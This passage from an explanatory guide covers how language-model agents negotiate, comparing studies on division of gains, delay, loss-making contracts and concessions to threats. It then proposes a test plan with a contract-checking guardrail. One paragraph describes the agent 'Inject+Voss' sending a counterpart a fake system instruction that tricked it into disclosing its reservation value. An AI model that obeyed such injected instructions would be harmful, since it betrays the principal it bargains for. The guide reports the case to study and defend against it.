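Scores without advice did not significantly raise the agreement rate for either model. In a separate test of the advice, Grok agents received it together with scores that other Grok agents had formed without it. With one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the scores had been formed. The same advice with random scores produced no significant gain over having no scores, so the agents needed both useful scores and the advice.

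The voting rule explains many of the failures. A deal needs four votes, so the four honest parties can pass one without the saboteur, but if the saboteur refuses, each of them has a veto. With two hard bargainers, about 90 per cent of the failed Gemini negotiations that used trust scores included a proposal that met every honest party's minimum but failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting against it. For Grok, the figure was up to 48 per cent. The hard bargainer recognised in only 0.8 per cent of these cases that its vote was decisive.

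Advice helped agents plan around the saboteur. Without trust scores, agents designed at most 13 per cent of the examined proposals to pass without its vote, compared with 41 to 52 per cent when they had both scores and advice. A platform could help more directly by telling each voter which combinations of votes would pass the deal.

### How many coalitions a designer has to consider

Three agents can form three coalitions larger than one agent and smaller than the full group. Five agents can form 25, ten can form 1,012 and twenty can form 1,048,554. Each coalition requires an estimate of what its members would earn without the other agents, and most of these coalitions will never have worked together.

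A designer can estimate an agent's Shapley value by averaging its contribution over a random sample of arrival orders. If the contribution has a standard deviation of 10 across orders, the average over 1,000 orders has a standard error of about 0.3. Sampling cannot confirm that a division is in the core, because a single unexamined coalition might gain by leaving. With twenty agents, a sample of 1,000 coalitions covers only about 0.1 per cent of the total.

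Errors in the estimates also affect the rules differently. Suppose the designer enters 100 instead of 90 for what A and B could earn together in the example. Under the Shapley value, C loses 3.3 and A and B gain 1.7 each. Under Ray and Vohra's rule with unrestricted threats, C loses the full 10. An equal error in the 60 that A and C could earn would still change the Shapley value but not Ray and Vohra's division, because that pair already gets more than it could earn by leaving. The designer should therefore check most carefully the estimates for the coalitions closest to leaving, which also gain the most by exaggerating.

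The amount a coalition earns may depend on how the other agents group themselves. On a shared machine, for example, what A and B earn together depends on whether C and D cooperate or compete with each other. The designer then needs to consider every way of dividing all the agents into coalitions, and for ten agents there are 115,975 ways.

The task is easier if the gains come only from pairs, as when each pair of agents can trade separately and no trade affects another. The Shapley value then splits each pair's joint gain equally, so twenty agents require 190 estimates, one for each pair. A platform can also refuse to enforce contracts that leave some agents out, but this removes a coalition's alternative only if its members cannot make the same deal elsewhere.

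Before dividing the gains, the designer has to establish how many agents there are. If A and B are both needed to earn 100, the Shapley value gives each 50. If A's principal registers two agents and makes both necessary, each of the three agents gets 33.3 and A's principal collects 66.7. Copying a software agent costs almost nothing, so a platform that uses the Shapley value has to count each principal once, however many agents it registers.

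## Testing how language-model agents bargain

A designer can calculate the division that a bargaining rule prescribes, but has to run tests to learn how a language-model agent will bargain. If the designer sets the payoffs in the test, the designer knows the best possible result and can compare the agents' deals with it.

### What to measure

In the running example, the fallbacks are 30 and 10 and the joint gain is 60. A test of such bargaining should measure six things.

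1. Agreement rate: how often the agents reach a deal. Talks without a joint gain need a separate count, because there the right result is no deal.
2. Share of the possible gain: how much of the 60 the agents realise. If they choose a plan that earns 90 instead of 100, they gain 50, or 83 per cent.
3. Division: each agent's gain over its fallback, as a share of the gain they realised.
4. Delay: the number of rounds, and what each round costs the principal.
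5. Deals worse than the fallback: how often an agent signs a contract that leaves its principal worse off than walking away.
6. Response to threats: how often the agent gives in, and its average payoff over all talks with a threat, including those in which the other side carries it out.

An agent can score well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an agent that accepts every offer has a perfect agreement rate, even if its share is small. An agent that always demands 80 gets a large share of each deal it closes, but it closes few.

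### Nine models compared with an equilibrium

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured all of these except the response to threats. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, or both get nothing. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. The best quantity equals average demand, which gives a joint gain of about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, so that the seller asks for less.

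The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends the perfect equilibrium of Rubinstein's game to agents that learn about each other from their offers. If the buyer opens, its first offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that ends the talks in round two. The talks last 1.25 rounds on average.

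The study covers 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Liang and Xu sorted the models into three tiers, the weakest of which contains each company's previous generation. The table shows the results of the 2,160 negotiations in which a model faced a copy of itself. The prompts gave both agents discount factors between 0.4 and 0.9 per round.

| | Agreement | Rounds | Share of possible gain | Share after discounting | Loss-making deals |
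|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tier | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | none |

The strongest models found the best contracts but took the longest, so discounting for delay wiped out their advantage. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the test, realised 98.7 per cent of the possible gain before discounting and only 50.8 per cent after. Gemini-2.5-Flash, from the weakest tier, kept 79.3 per cent because it settled more quickly.

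Part of the delay came from the sellers' first offers. In equilibrium, the seller first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer will accept, so the buyer's answer reveals its demand. Models playing the seller instead proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand, and then haggled.

The agents lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gain to delay, depending on the discount factors. Whether a principal would lose this much depends on how long a round takes. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, so the loss matters mainly when a person has to approve each offer. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts, the talks lengthened from an average of 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the agents realised the same share of the gain.

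The models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, but every negotiation had a joint gain and both fallbacks were zero, so almost any deal was better than none. The test therefore does not show whether these models would walk away when no good deal exists.

### Contracts that lose money

The prompts told every agent to refuse contracts with a negative expected profit. Most violations came from two older models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. At least one side accepted a loss in 36.2 per cent of deals for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. The rate was 2.9 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third model in the weakest tier, which can reason step by step.

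Buyers made about four fifths of these errors, by paying more than they could expect to earn. A seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, but a buyer has to estimate how much it will sell. For example, a buyer with low demand might accept 60 units at 42 each because it can resell them for 60 each. It would pay 2,520 and earn only about 2,395, because about 20 units would go unsold.

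The strongest models made no such error in 720 negotiations with themselves. The true rate could still be up to 0.4 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, three of the 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. At that rate, if a company signed 10,000 contracts a year, about 20 would lose money for one side. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weak models and lighter monitoring for strong ones, but a check takes little enough compute to run on every contract.

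Real fallbacks are rarely zero. If A's fallback is 30, a contract that pays A 20 is profitable but still worse than no deal. An agent may miss this more easily than a plain loss. The driving agents that bargained over road space sometimes ignored fallbacks stated in their prompts.

### The division depends on the opponent

In talks between copies of the same model, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' strongest models with each other. The table combines the results of both sets of talks. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 is calculated from the averages they report.

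| Buyer's share of the gain | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max buys | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu rank Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in talks between companies, but Qwen3-Max was the best buyer of the three against each seller separately. Gemini-3-Pro tended to open by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the gain, and got an average of 66.7 per cent as a buyer. The averages leave out talks between copies of the same model, so half of Gemini-3-Pro's opponents were Qwen3-Max sellers, who gave away far more than the others, while Qwen3-Max's average as a buyer included none of them.

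The best buyer was also by far the worst seller, which a single ranking would hide. A company that buys as often as it sells, and meets all three models equally often, would get 55 per cent of the gain with Gemini-3-Pro, 49 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 46 per cent with Qwen3-Max.

*PieArena* is a benchmark built on negotiation exercises from business-school courses. It tests models against copies of themselves, against other models and against people. Its ranking method corrects for systematic advantages in the set-up and gives a margin of uncertainty for each model's rank.

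A ranking also leaves out how principals respond to each other's choice of model. We can treat the table as a game between the two principals, sometimes called a meta-game, in which each picks a model to maximise its own share. Qwen3-Max is the buyer's best choice whatever the seller picks. The seller's best reply to Qwen3-Max is GPT-5.2, which leaves the seller with 41 per cent, though Gemini-3-Pro does almost as well and the difference is within the sampling error. If both principals make these best choices, neither uses Gemini-3-Pro, even though it has the best overall average.

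When two models from the same company bargained, the stronger one did better as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 kept 65 per cent when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept 48 per cent when it sold to GPT-5.2. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out about 0.4 rounds longer.

### Patience that a principal sets in the prompt

More patient agents got a larger share, as in the alternating-offers game, but the effect was much weaker than in equilibrium. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, the buyer got 71 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in equilibrium. When the factors were swapped, the buyer got 40 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in equilibrium.

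Liang and Xu attribute 90 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but their calculation explains only 15 per cent of the total variation. It compares patience with the model's tier, the level of demand and the order of offers, but not with the company that made the model. The buyer's average share differs by 31 percentage points between the two patience settings above, about as much as it differs between Alibaba's and OpenAI's models.

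The discount factor in a prompt need not match the principal's true one, so a principal can choose it strategically. Liang and Xu tested prompt factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, with the counterpart's factor fixed at 0.9. When the principal's true factor was also 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers with that factor in the prompt. As buyers, five of the nine earned more on average when the prompt made them less patient than their principal, contrary to what the basic theory suggests. When the principal's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt.

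Choosing the best setting for each situation raised the average payoff by about 75 for buyers and 18 for sellers, in a game with an average joint gain of about 1,560. These figures are probably too high, because Liang and Xu chose the best setting from the same talks they used to measure the improvement. Each agent also knew the other's discount factor, which real negotiators rarely would.

### Warm and ruthless agents

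For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents, then had every agent bargain with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and could walk away without a deal. The first report covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

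The researchers used another model, GPT-4.5, to score each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. They also earned more points in the rental and job talks, where agents could trade concessions on several issues. But in the deals they closed, warm agents got less than cold ones, and dominant agents got more.

This is why the measured division has to include failed talks. Suppose A's ruthless agent gets 45 of the joint gain of 60 whenever it reaches a deal, but reaches one in only half of its talks. Its average gain across all talks is 22.5. A warm agent that gets 27 in 95 per cent of its talks averages 25.7, even though it gets less from each deal.

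One entrant, "The Art of the Deal", was told to win ruthlessly, without regard for fairness. Its counterparts often walked away, so it had trouble earning anything. Another, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport, then use what it had learned to get as much as possible. According to MIT Sloan, it did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its priorities and its walk-away point before each negotiation.

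An agent called "Inject+Voss" got good terms by exploiting a weakness of language models. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, ranging from the counterpart's opening offer to its best and final one. The message included a promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. A counterpart that complied revealed its reservation value, so an agent can lose its bargaining position even if it doesn't intend to disclose anything.

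The link between warmth and success is a correlation. Participants wrote their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have given better instructions in other respects. A stronger test would compare otherwise identical prompts with and without the same friendly sentences. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. An agent with a fallback near zero may put up with a rude counterpart.

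### Stronger and weaker models in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with goods that people owned. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then traded without consulting them. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran three more copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price in the market was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken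 folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. A principal therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to find out whether its agent bargains badly, even if it compares the results of several markets.

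Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. The $6 difference was no longer significant after Anthropic controlled for asking prices. Ruthless instructions also made little difference in the company's later book swap.

### Why instructions mattered more in some tests

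The MIT competition found that instructions affected the results, while Anthropic's tests found that they hardly mattered. Their designs explain much of the difference.

All the agents in the competition used the same model, so nearly all consistent differences between them came from the prompts. Vaccaro and colleagues had picked GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed prompts faithfully in early trials. Participants could refine their prompts over several days, and each agent took part in hundreds of negotiations, enough to detect small effects. In Project Deal, by contrast, the instructions came from interviews of less than ten minutes. With only 69 people and such varied goods, an effect of a dollar or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

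The alternatives to a deal may also have mattered. A ruthless agent in the competition lost the whole deal when its counterpart walked away, whereas a seller in Project Deal could offer the same bicycle to somebody else and so lost less by driving away one buyer. None of these tests varied the alternatives, so this explanation is a guess.

The studies also tested different kinds of instruction. In Project Deal, higher asking prices went with higher sale prices, while an aggressive tone added little. Liang and Xu changed a number in the agent's payoff formula and found a large effect on the division. Current models may respond more reliably to a number than to a request to be tough. A principal that wants better terms should therefore set the reservation value and the opening offer first, and test any instructions about tone separately.

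### Giving in to a threat to walk away

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) included threats in a test of 18 recent models. In one task, two groups divide three packages each of food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The model speaks for one group, and a script controls the other. The model's instructions are to maximize the two groups' combined total.

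| Value of one package | Firewood | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's group | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| The other group | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The highest possible total is 42 points, reached when the model's group gets all the firewood and the other group gets all the water. The other group demands to keep one package of firewood, which would give the model's group 18 points and itself 22, a total of 40. It threatens to leave if the model refuses, and if it leaves, each group gets 5 points.

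In all three runs, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, correctly stated that moving the firewood would raise the total from 40 to 42, then accepted the split worth 40. It did the same in three more runs with greater reasoning effort. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a weaker open-weight model, rejected that split in all three of its runs and got 42. It miscalculated both totals each time, but the split it chose was still the better one.

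Wu and colleagues count Astra's concession as a failure. But if the other group had left, the two groups would have had only 10 points between them. If p is the probability that the other group backs down, refusing is better when

42p + 10(1 − p) > 40,

which requires p to be above 94 per cent. Suppose that Astra had cared only about its own group. Keeping the same food and getting the last package of firewood would have raised its points from 18 to 23, so refusing would have been worthwhile with p above 72 per cent. The other group would have dropped from 19 points to 5 by leaving, so a purely self-interested counterpart would probably have backed down. Astra could not be sure of that, and giving up two points to avoid losing 30 was a reasonable choice.

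Astra's real mistake was to overlook a trade of one package of food for the last package of firewood. That trade would have given its own group 19 points instead of 18, and the other group 23 instead of 22. In the lines that Wu and colleagues quote, Astra mentions that moving food would not change the total, but never proposes this trade. Because both groups would have gained, Astra could have offered it without calling the threat a bluff.

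The same pattern appears across the benchmark's conflict tasks. With a cooperative counterpart, the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split in 84 per cent of runs. When the counterpart pushed and threatened to leave, they found the best split in 14 per cent of runs and accepted the counterpart's split in 81 per cent. More capable models asked about the other side's needs more often but also gave in more often. Models also gave in more often with greater reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 90 per cent of runs by default and in 96 per cent with high effort.

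These concessions reduced the points earned only slightly. Astra always reached a deal in these tasks and realised 95.5 per cent of the best total on average. Nemotron realised 89.8 per cent when it reached a deal but failed to reach one in 17 per cent of runs. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, its average is about 75 per cent. Yet Nemotron scores 53 on the benchmark's own scale for handling conflict and Astra scores 16, because that scale gives half marks for holding firm without getting the best deal and none for giving in.

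Single runs also do not show whether giving in would attract more threats. If Astra considers the split of 23 and 19 fair, the demand raises the other group's gain over its fallback from 14 to 17. Under Yudkowsky's method for answering unfair demands, Astra should accept with a probability just below 14/17, or 82 per cent. An agent following that policy would accept in all six runs about 30 per cent of the time, so a designer would need many more runs to distinguish it from an agent that always gives in.

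These results may not carry over to agents that bargain for a principal, since the models were told to maximise the joint total. The script also made firmness look safer than it is. In a closely related task, the other side was scripted to accept any complete split after pushing four times. Older models also differed widely in how they responded to threats in the surrogate-goal test.

### A test plan

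The designer of agents A and B could combine the strengths of these studies in a single test, which varies the following things independently.

1. The fallback. Keep B's fallback at 10 and set A's to 10, 30, 50 and 95. Under an equal split of the joint gain, A should get 50, 60 and 70 in the first three cases. With 95, there is no joint gain and A should walk away. If A gets about 60 in each of the first three cases, it is ignoring its fallback.
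2. The opponent. Use a copy of the agent, two models from other companies, a script that never lowers its demand, and an agent that tries to extract A's reservation value with fake system instructions.
3. The role. Let each model play both A and B, and let each side make the first offer in half of the talks.
4. The threat. Include talks without a threat, and talks in which the opponent threatens to leave unless A accepts 10 less than its equal share. Give A a record of how often this opponent has carried out earlier threats, such as 10 or 90 per cent of the time, and have the opponent behave accordingly.

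A can accept a certain 50 or refuse, which yields its equal share of 60 if the opponent backs down and its fallback of 30 if not. Refusing gives A more on average if the opponent backs down more than two thirds of the time. A should refuse when the opponent has carried out only 10 per cent of its threats and usually accept when it has carried out 90 per cent. An agent that gives the same answer in both cases is not weighing the risk.

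Four fallbacks, five opponents, four combinations of role and first offer, and three threat conditions make 240 settings. Running 15 talks in each, as in the main part of Liang and Xu's study, would take 3,600 talks in total. The results for any single setting would still be noisy, but each fallback would appear in 900 talks. That is enough to detect a fall in the agreement rate from 95 to 90 per cent, which requires about 430 talks in each group being compared.

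Ordinary software should check every contract before the agent can accept it.

1. Both agents enter the final terms in fixed fields with stated units. In Liang and Xu's data, four contracts had a price per unit in the field for the total payment.
2. The software calculates the principal's expected payoff from these terms. For a buyer, it uses expected sales, not the quantity ordered.
3. It compares the result with its own copy of the reservation value, and blocks the contract if the payoff is lower.
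4. It records the blocked contract as an error by the agent, so that the guardrail does not hide a weak model in the test results.

The counterpart must not see which contracts the software blocks, or it could work out the reservation value from the rejections.

If A's reservation value is 30, a contract that gives A 31 would pass the check, even though A could have had 60. The designer therefore also has to track how the gains are divided over many deals, separately for each opponent and role, and repeat the test whenever a provider updates its model.
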